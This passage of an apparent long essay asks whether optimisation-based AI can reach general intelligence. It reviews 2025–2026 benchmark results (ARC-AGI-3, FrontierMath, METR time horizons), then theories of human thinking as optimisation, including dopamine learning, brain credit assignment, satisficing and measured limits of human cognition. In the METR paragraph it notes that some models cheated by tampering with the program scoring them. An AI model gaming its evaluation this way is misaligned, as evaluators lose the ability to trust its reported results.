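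Chollet favours combining the two, and the combination seems to work. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle benchmarks he started, reports that the best open-source entry in the first stage of its 2026 competition was a small language model. It played unfamiliar games by writing and running Python code. As in AlphaEvolve, a network trained by gradient descent proposes the programs.

### Predictions against the record

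Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to resist systems that rely on stored knowledge, so they are a good test of predicted ceilings. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. By the end of that year, the best had passed 50%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported that the new model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000.

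A higher score, 99.9%, spread more widely, but it came from a different harness, the program that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The harness used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and the newer model's 62.7%, because both scores came from the standard harness.

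OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it accumulated. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The complaint has some merit, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But a harness is engineered outside the trained network, and if it contributes enough, the score no longer measures the network alone. ARC Prize has not called Astra an AGI on the basis of either figure.

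Mathematics shows a similar jump. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%, but on a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI, which runs the test, published the corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole. The corrections make the exact size of the rise uncertain, but they cannot explain most of it.

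METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Some models have cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scored them, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its result.

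Rapid progress on a benchmark is partly a selection effect. Researchers build new tests from tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have room to rise, and developers then work on those weaknesses. Even so, a low ceiling would have shown up on these tests, and predictions that systems built around gradient-trained networks would stay near the bottom have failed, in some cases within months. The claim that such systems can never reach general intelligence at any scale is harder to test with benchmarks, because no single score would refute it.

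Scores have kept rising since. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on an index that combines many tests, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. But a higher score does not always make a model more useful. The blogger thezvi judged OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and kept using a rival model for most work.

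### Where current systems still fall short

METR's main measure, the 50% horizon, is the length of task that a system completes half the time. An employee who failed half of their two-day assignments, and couldn't tell which, would soon lose the job. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The independence assumption is crude, but the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is large under any reasonable assumption.

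AI research is another test, and developers have every reason to automate it fully. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, but Help Net Security reported that people still stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that agents are worse at judging which conclusions are worth drawing than at writing the code.

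Progress in robotics is real but narrower. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate, a robot sorting 1,000 parts a day would get about 40 wrong. Sorting parts in a factory is also far more predictable than tidying a stranger's kitchen. The main obstacle may be the shortage of real-world data that Erden described.

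### What researchers expect

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, an interviewer asked 97 machine-learning researchers whether systems able to replace all human jobs would ever exist. At some point in the conversation, 73 of them said yes, though often not within 50 years. Those who said it would never happen most often gave the reason that they could not see current progress leading to such systems. That reason depends on the state of the field in early 2022, so it carries little weight now.

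The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel report on the future of the field and asked a narrower question, whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who expects AGI to need a new architecture or objective, but still to be trained with gradients, would have given the same answer, though critics often cite the result as evidence against neural networks. The survey also predates the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath.

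Several prominent sceptics hold roughly that view. LeCun said in 2025 that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says it has been followed by a new age of research, "just with big computers". Both have committed their careers to alternatives, so they have a stake in being right.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. LeCun has suggested that today's language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead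 Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

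## Is human thinking a form of optimisation?

The reply that human thinking is also optimisation could mean that natural selection optimised the brain, that the brain optimises as it learns, that people optimise when they choose, or that a single objective governs the whole mind. One of these claims could be true without the others.

### Evolution

Suppose 1% of a population carries a variant that gives them 1% more surviving offspring than everyone else, and each individual inherits its variant from a single parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, so after about 920 generations carriers make up 99% of the population. Average fitness rises throughout, because if each variant's fitness is fixed, selection can only raise the average, much as gradient descent with small steps can only lower a loss.

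However, selection acts only on a mutation's immediate effects, so a harmful mutation will usually disappear even if later mutations would have combined with it to produce a better design. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres leave from the back. Vertebrates presumably keep their arrangement because eyes partway between the two designs would see worse.

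Fitness also depends on what other organisms do, so selection has no fixed objective. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours are tall. If they were all half the height, they would get the same light and need much less wood, but one short tree among tall ones would be shaded. Selection can therefore favour every step towards a result that is worse for the whole population.

Even perfect natural selection would not make organisms pursue fitness themselves. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads people to sweets. People who use contraception are not maximising their number of descendants.

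Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, objected to the assumption that selection has optimised every trait. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on arches has them, but mosaics fill those in St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them. Some traits may be similar by-products. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, invented an adaptive story for each, and explained any apparent imperfection as a trade-off with some other demand, so that even imperfection counted as a result of adaptation.

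Gould later stressed that natural selection "obviously happens" and that the paper criticised the idea that selection explains everything in the form of organisms. Queller's *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995) parodied the paper and criticised it as a "rhetorical programme".

Optimality can still be a useful hypothesis if a biologist fixes the objective first. Geoffrey Parker studied male dung flies, which fertilise more of a female's eggs the longer they mate but lose time they could spend finding another female. He calculated that mating for about 41 minutes would fertilise the most eggs per minute. The flies averaged about 36 minutes. The calculation could have been badly wrong, so the close match is some evidence for the hypothesis.

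Nobody has done anything similar for general intelligence. Reading, algebra and chess are at most a few thousand years old, so selection cannot have shaped the brain specifically for them. Much of what people mean by intelligence may be a by-product in Gould and Lewontin's sense.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Learning within a lifetime is a better candidate, because researchers can compare the brain's activity with the terms of a particular learning rule.

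The best-studied rule concerns the prediction of rewards. Let V(t) be the total reward an animal can expect from time t onwards:

V(t) = expected value of r(t) + γr(t + 1) + γ²r(t + 2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The obvious way to check a prediction is to wait for all the later rewards, but the animal would have to remember what it had predicted and why. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology in the 1980s, compares each prediction with the next one instead. If the predictions are right, V(now) equals r + γV(next) on average. The temporal-difference error measures the mismatch:

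δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

A positive error means that things have turned out better than predicted, and the learner raises V(now). A negative error means the opposite.

For example, suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1, and let the prediction just before the light stay at 0, since the light can't be predicted. The error is then V(light) − 0 when the light comes on and 1 − V(light) when the juice arrives. If V(light) starts at 0 and each trial halves the error at the juice, the errors change as follows.

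| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, with the juice left out | 1 | −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys learned to earn a drop of fruit juice by touching a lever when a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened at that moment to cause the drop, so the brain must have stored a prediction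 of when the juice would arrive.

The rule also accounts for an older finding called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to correct.

*Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) examined timing. In related experiments that Schultz and colleagues cite, juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again. Their activity dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late. The simplest version of the model would also produce a dip at the usual time after early juice, so it needs an extra assumption, such as that the animal stops waiting once the juice arrives.

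Later experiments switched dopamine neurons on and off during learning to test cause and effect. They suggest that dopamine also helps animals learn that one event follows another, even when neither brings a reward. It may therefore carry a more general teaching signal than the original theory proposed.

This is better evidence than a description of behaviour, because it connects a measurable signal in the brain to a term in an equation. In the example, the change in V(light) is exactly a step of gradient descent on ½(1 − V(light))². With a longer chain of events, V(next) is also an estimate, and the rule treats it as fixed even though learning will change it. So temporal-difference learning resembles gradient descent, but in general it is not gradient descent on any single objective.

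Schultz and colleagues also pointed out the limits of a single broadcast number. The neurons respond in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. If an animal learned from this signal alone, it might approach food when it was thirsty. The researchers expected other parts of the brain to track which kind of reward had arrived.

### Looking back from the reward

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the standard account in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone before each drop of sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and another about ten minutes. The first group took 94 trials on average to start licking in anticipation, and the second took 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both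 groups needed about the same total time, so giving mice ten times as many trials per hour did not speed up their learning.

Learning seemed to depend on the interval between rewards rather than the interval between tones. When sugar water followed only half of the tones, mice needed about 45 rewards to learn, roughly half as many as when it followed every tone. Adding tones of a different pitch during the ten-minute gaps did not slow learning.

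Burke and colleagues explain this with a retrospective rule. When a reward arrives, the animal looks back and updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward, and it learns more from each reward when rewards are rare. A temporal-difference model could fit the same data if its learning rate grew with the time between rewards, but they object that the theory gives no reason for this.

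Burke and colleagues also found that the parts of the dopamine pattern did not develop together. In the juice example, the burst at the light and the dip after a missing reward both have the size V(light), so they should appear at the same time. In the mice that received sugar water after half of the tones, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107. They accept that a modified temporal-difference model, in which animals learn the timing of the reward later, might explain the delay.

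Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found evidence for the other side. They gave mice extra rewards on top of the ones that followed a familiar cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the familiar cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue came before the extra rewards, neither changed. This makes sense if mice look forwards, because the familiar cue is less useful for predicting a reward when rewards can also arrive without warning. A mouse that only looked back would find in both cases that the familiar cue preceded a smaller share of rewards. A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as support for temporal-difference learning, with errors that depend on what the animal believes about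 its situation.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this interpretation premature. If two cues come before the same reward, a mouse may start to treat them as similar, and the second cue would then protect the first cue's association with the reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* also complicates the temporal-difference account. Dopamine sometimes rises steadily as a reward approaches, depending on the time between trials. Temporal-difference models can reproduce this by changing the discount factor, but it is unclear why the factor should change with that interval.

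Both sides agree that dopamine helps change what an animal has learned, but they disagree about which calculation the brain performs. Temporal-difference learning is close to error minimisation, while the retrospective rule estimates a statistical relationship, which looks less like a search for the best option.

### Assigning credit in the brain

Dopamine neurons send a similar signal to large areas of the brain. This signal can convey to many connections that something went better than expected, but not which of them contributed to the result.

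Artificial networks solve this problem with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, the output is w₁w₂ for an input of 1, and the target is 1. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to

(1 − w₁w₂) · w₂.

The change in the first weight therefore depends on the second, w₂. A computer can look up w₂ in its memory, but a synapse has no obvious way to detect the strength of a synapse on another cell. To make the same calculation, a brain with many layers would seem to need backward connections that exactly match the forward ones. Backpropagation's errors can also be negative, whereas neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. The errors also leave the network's activity unchanged, but feedback connections in the cortex affect the activity of the cells they reach.

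Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward connections do not have to match the forward ones. In the two-weight network, this means replacing w₂ in the expression above with an arbitrary fixed number b. Suppose b is −1 and both weights start at 0.01. The first steps push w₁ below zero, which is the wrong direction. But the change in w₂ depends on w₁, so w₂ soon becomes negative too, matching the sign of b. The product of the two weights is then positive and rises towards 1. However, random feedback works much less well than backpropagation in deep networks on hard image tasks.

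In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that the cortex might represent errors as differences in activity. Feedback would push a neuron's activity towards a level that gives a better result, and the neuron's synapses would learn from the difference between its activity before and after the push. The brain would not need a separate network to carry errors, and each synapse would use only information available at its own cell.

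Predictive coding is a related proposal. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and some neurons represent the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the total squared error, then changes its weights. Under certain conditions, these weight changes are close to those of backpropagation.

Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain might benefit from not copying backpropagation too closely. In their alternative, called prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights change afterwards. Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but can't hear the water because its ear is injured. It should learn not to expect the sound while still expecting the smell.

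A network with three weights, all equal to 1, shows the difference. The sight of the river activates a hidden unit, which predicts the sound and the smell. Backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound to 0.8 each. The prediction for the sound falls to 0.64, but the prediction for the smell also falls, to 0.8, even though it was already correct.

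In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, the level that best fits the river, the silence and the smell together. Each weight then changes to reduce the remaining error in the unit it feeds into. The weights into the hidden unit and to the sound fall to 0.93 and 0.91, while the weight to the smell rises to 1.04 to compensate. The prediction for the sound falls to 0.85 and the one for the smell only to about 0.97. The smell prediction therefore falls about a sixth as much as the sound prediction, compared with more than half as much under backpropagation. Song and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments on learning in people and rats.

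Nobody has shown directly that the cortex uses any of these methods. If it does use one, learning in the brain is optimisation in the same sense as gradient descent, because physical machinery reduces an error. The weight changes still need not follow the gradient of the final error. The brain may also use rules that strengthen connections between cells that are active together, and these rules do not require an error.

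### Maximising and satisficing

The classical theory of choice treats rational choice as optimisation. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if they calculate nothing.

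Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people's choices break one of the conditions. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they reduced both probabilities to a quarter, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utility function for money fits both majority choices. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies

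u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000),

and the second implies

0.2 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 · u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people's choices depend on wording. Many prefer a sure option when a question describes the outcomes of a disease programme as lives saved, but prefer to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths.

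The economist Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that people lack the information and computing power to maximise. He proposed that they satisfice, meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. Someone looking for a flat might set a maximum rent and commute, then take the first flat within both limits. If nothing suitable turns up for weeks, they lower their standards.

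Satisficing is sometimes the best possible policy, even though it can look like a rejection of optimisation. Suppose flats vary in quality evenly from 0 to 1, each viewing takes effort worth 0.02 on the same scale, and someone can view as many as they like. If they already have a flat of quality x, the average gain from one more viewing is (1 − x)²/2. This equals the effort of a viewing when x is 0.8, so the best strategy is to take the first flat that scores at least 0.8, which requires five viewings on average. Simon would reply that nobody flat-hunting knows these numbers or does the calculation. An observer can describe the person as maximising quality minus search effort, but in their head the person only compares each flat with a standard.

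### The cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended this idea from viewing flats to thinking itself in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They propose that people tend to use mental strategies that maximise

expected utility of the result − cost of the thinking.

A strategy scores lower the more time and effort it takes, and limits on memory and attention restrict which strategies are available. A quick rule of thumb that causes occasional mistakes can score higher than a careful calculation that is always right.

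One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. According to Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues, people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate in steps until another step is no longer worth the effort.

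A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose someone would estimate 40% if they thought for long enough, and each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Each percentage point of error carries a penalty of one unit, and so does each step. From 10%, the first step reduces the error by 6 points, the second by 4.8, and so on. The ninth step reduces it by slightly more than 1, but the tenth would reduce it by only 0.8, so the person should stop after nine steps, at about 36%. From 65%, they should stop after eight steps, at about 44%. If the penalty for each step is two units instead, the best stopping points are about 30% and 48%. The anchor still affects the answer, although the person is using their limited effort as well as possible.

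The theory predicts that anchoring will be stronger under time pressure and weaker when rewards for accuracy are larger. Time pressure does tend to strengthen anchoring. Rewards for accuracy reduce it most when people came up with the anchor themselves, and often make little difference when an experimenter supplied the anchor. Lieder and his colleagues suggest this is because people are less sure which way to adjust from an experimenter's anchor, so extra effort helps less.

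Resource rationality is easy to misuse. If researchers can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing people's mistakes, they can make almost any mistake look optimal. Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about explanations in biology. The effort needs to be measured independently, for example by timing each step, and the same measure should then predict behaviour in a new task. Comparing strategies also takes effort, so the theory must explain how people find the best one. Lieder and Griffiths do not think people solve this problem afresh each time. Evolution and experience could have solved it earlier, in which case most of the optimisation happened before the thought it explains.

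### One objective for the whole mind

Some theories go further and propose one objective for everything the mind does. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act and perceive in ways that keep a quantity called variational free energy low. For an observation o, possible hidden causes s, and beliefs q(s) about those causes, it is

F = average under q of [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)].

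Free energy equals the surprise of the observation, −ln p(o), plus a term that measures how far the beliefs are from those Bayes' rule would give. The second term cannot be negative, so free energy is never lower than the surprise.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of rain overnight, and that the street will be wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the morning the street is wet. If they keep their belief in rain at 20%, the free energy is about 1.86. Raising it to 69%, as Bayes' rule prescribes, lowers the free energy to 1.35, the lowest possible value. In Friston's theory, perception lowers free energy by updating beliefs in this way, and action can lower it by bringing about the observations that the organism expects.

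One objection to the free energy principle is that an organism that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that people do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so hunger and boredom there would surprise them. The reply works, but it treats what an organism seeks as part of what it expects. If a theorist can choose those expectations to fit the behaviour, the principle does not rule out any behaviour. Friston has compared it to the principle of least action in physics and said that it cannot be falsified. Specific models based on it, such as predictive coding in a particular part of the brain, can be wrong.

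*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes a different objective. It suggests that intelligence and its abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. A sufficiently powerful learner in a rich enough environment might therefore develop perception, memory and social skills without a separate objective for each.

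Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that animals and people have several objectives, such as food, safety and company, and that combining these into a single number fixes their relative weights in advance. A learner that keeps the objectives separate can adapt faster when priorities change. The argument resembles Schultz and colleagues' worry about an animal that approaches food when it is thirsty.

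*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Precup and Singh also co-wrote, shows that some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent keeps passing two junctions in turn and is supposed to be consistent, turning left at both or right at both. If both consistent policies earn the highest possible total, M, their combined total is 2M. The two inconsistent policies collect the same four rewards in different pairs, so they also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the agent gets as much reward for being inconsistent as for being consistent. A reward that also depended on the agent's previous turn would solve this particular problem, but the existence of a suitable reward means less the more freedom the theorist has to design it.

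### Any behaviour maximises something

If the objective can be chosen after the fact, anything a person does maximises some utility function. Given a complete record of what a person did, we can define a function that assigns 1 to that record and 0 to every other, and the person will have maximised it. The function can also cover what the person would do in situations that never arose, by assigning 1 to every history in which each action matches the person's dispositions. The same construction works for a stone, so calling people optimisers in this sense does not distinguish them from stones.

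Expected-utility theory escapes the objection only if someone specifies the outcomes in advance. Kahneman and Tversky could show a contradiction because they took the outcomes to be amounts of money. A defender could say that getting nothing after giving up a certain 3,000 is a worse outcome than getting nothing after a gamble that was unlikely to pay off, because it brings more regret. This distinction adds an outcome, and the contradiction disappears. People do feel regret, so the defender may be right, but needs evidence besides these choices of how much regret people feel.

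An objective chosen after the fact can still be informative if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Describing 1,000 yes-or-no choices with the trivial utility function takes 1,000 bits, as many as listing them, and doesn't help predict choice 1,001. Suppose a researcher considers only objectives that can be described in 20 bits, of which there are about a million. If someone made 40 choices by tossing a coin, the chance that any of these objectives would fit all 40 is at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million. A fit would be good evidence that the objective captured a real pattern in the choices, and the objective would also predict the next one. Real choices are noisy, so the test would have to allow some errors, but a simple objective that predicts most of a person's new choices would still be a discovery.

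### What happens after a disturbance

Another test is whether a system recovers from interference. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. Gradient descent on the loss (w − 3)² passes the test. If someone changes w to 50 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 3. A building crew also passes, because it rebuilds a wall that someone knocks down at night. Billiard balls and satellites fail. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite that is pushed into a new orbit stays there.

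The test improves on the trivial utility function because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. An observer who describes someone in bed all day as maximising time in bed can check this by locking the person out of the bedroom. The description predicts that the person will look for another bed, so it fails if they go to work instead.

Flint's definition includes some very simple systems. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and a metal bar whose temperature evens out seems to as well. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand. A wall across the slope would stop the ball, but a person carrying the ball to the bottom would walk round it. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, describes agents as a special kind of optimisation process that, unlike a ball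 in a valley, tries to bring about changes. It notes that the terminology has not settled. Flint's definition excludes some things people would call optimisation, such as a program that finds the minimum of a formula in one step by algebra, because there is no process to disturb along the way.

Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a different target. A ball in a valley will settle somewhere new only if someone reshapes the valley. A person on the way to meet a friend can read a short message about a different café and go there instead, still finding a way round closed roads. People can use the same abilities to pursue an enormous range of targets, including ones they had not thought of a minute earlier. This is a strong reason to regard deliberate human planning as optimisation in a substantial sense, even though people do it imperfectly and stop when a plan is good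 enough.

Some learning also passes this test. People who throw balls at a target while wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss at first and then gradually correct their aim. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the other side and correct themselves again. Their aim returns to the target after each disturbance, as we would expect if they were learning from their errors.

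Other kinds of thinking are harder to describe as optimisation. Flint does not count a network that recognises faces in a single pass as an optimising system, even though it was trained by optimisation. A person who recognises a friend at a glance may not be searching for the best answer either. Daydreams also have no obvious target to return to after an interruption.

The test gives little support to the idea that a whole life has one objective. Someone who loses a job may move to another city, learn a different trade and end up with new ambitions, with no tendency to return to the life they had planned. Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the range of starting points, so being alive and reasonably content is too broad a target, because it describes a vast range of lives.

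## How well can we measure the limits of human cognition?

Showing that people optimise would not show how well they do it, or how much better anything else could do. Psychologists have measured mental abilities for more than a century, but most of their tests compare people with one another rather than measure the limits of human ability.

### What an IQ score means

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistic called the general factor, or g. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the dominant model of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory puts g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

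Testers calculate an IQ by comparing a person's answers with those of a sample of people of similar age. They set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 therefore means someone did better than about 98% of people.

Test publishers set the average IQ at 100 by convention, so the scale has no natural zero. Suppose one person has an IQ of 140 and another has an IQ of 70. If a publisher instead set the average at 500 and used 100 points for every 15 on the IQ scale, the same two people would score 767 and 300. The first score would then be more than two and a half times the second, instead of twice. If the average were 0, the second score would be negative. The ratio changes even though the people haven't, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on such a scale.

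IQ has no natural unit. Testers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve, so the steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because the scale defines them that way. The scores rank people but can't show how much they differ in ability, just as the finishing order of a race can't show how much faster the winner was.

IQ also becomes imprecise at the top. About one person in 32,000 should reach 160, so a calibration sample of 2,000 people will probably include nobody at that level. The highest-ranked of 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so a higher score would not correspond to any living person's rank.

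Because g comes from differences between people, it gives no information about limits that everyone shares. If nobody could keep more than a few things in mind at once, that limit would not lower anyone's IQ.

### How much people can hold in mind

Some psychologists have tried to measure shared limits directly. In 1956, George Miller put the capacity of working memory at seven items, plus or minus two, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. Nelson Cowan revised this to about four in 2001, using experiments that made it hard for people to rehearse or group the items, since both can raise the count.

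The amount of information in an item varies. Seven binary digits carry 7 bits, seven decimal digits about 23, and seven words from a list of 1,000 about 70. Miller's limit applied to chunks, the units into which people group what they perceive, and later work found that experts use larger chunks than beginners. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues described a student whose digit span rose from 7 to 79 over many months of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When he switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. Apparently he could still hold only about as many chunks as before, but had learned to fit more digits into each.

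### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to express human performance in bits, which would allow comparisons across tasks and with machines. They concluded that people act on information at roughly 10 bits per second.

One example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Treating every key as equally likely would give a much higher figure, but typists slow down sharply when the characters are random.

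Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded separates perception from movement, because the solver inspects the cube before putting on the blindfold and turning it. One champion inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in about 65 bits at about 12 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
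| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister are more interested in the gap between this rate and the eye's capacity. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times what a person seems to use.

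The result depends partly on what the researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) reports estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. The higher figure for speech in the table is based on sounds.

The number of bits in a message may also differ from the amount of information a person perceives. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to sequences of stimuli, and each extra bit slowed their reactions by 32 milliseconds. But even when every step carried the same number of bits, reaction times still depended on how the sequence was organised.

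Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise control of many muscles, with constant corrections from sight and touch, but it counts as one choice among a few possible turns. Jiang adds that all the estimates come from people acting through their own bodies. Plans or meanings might form faster in the brain than anyone can express them, but nobody has measured whether they do.

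Zheng and Meister doubt this. They think people feel that their inner life is richer than their speech because they could do any of a thousand things in the next second, although they can do only one. They also argue against the suggestion that much more information enters the brain unconsciously, citing kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual system partly rewired itself. The kittens saw only orientations within a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example is a weak answer because it covers only one very simple regularity, whereas a child also learns to recognise hundreds of faces and voices without trying to memorise them.

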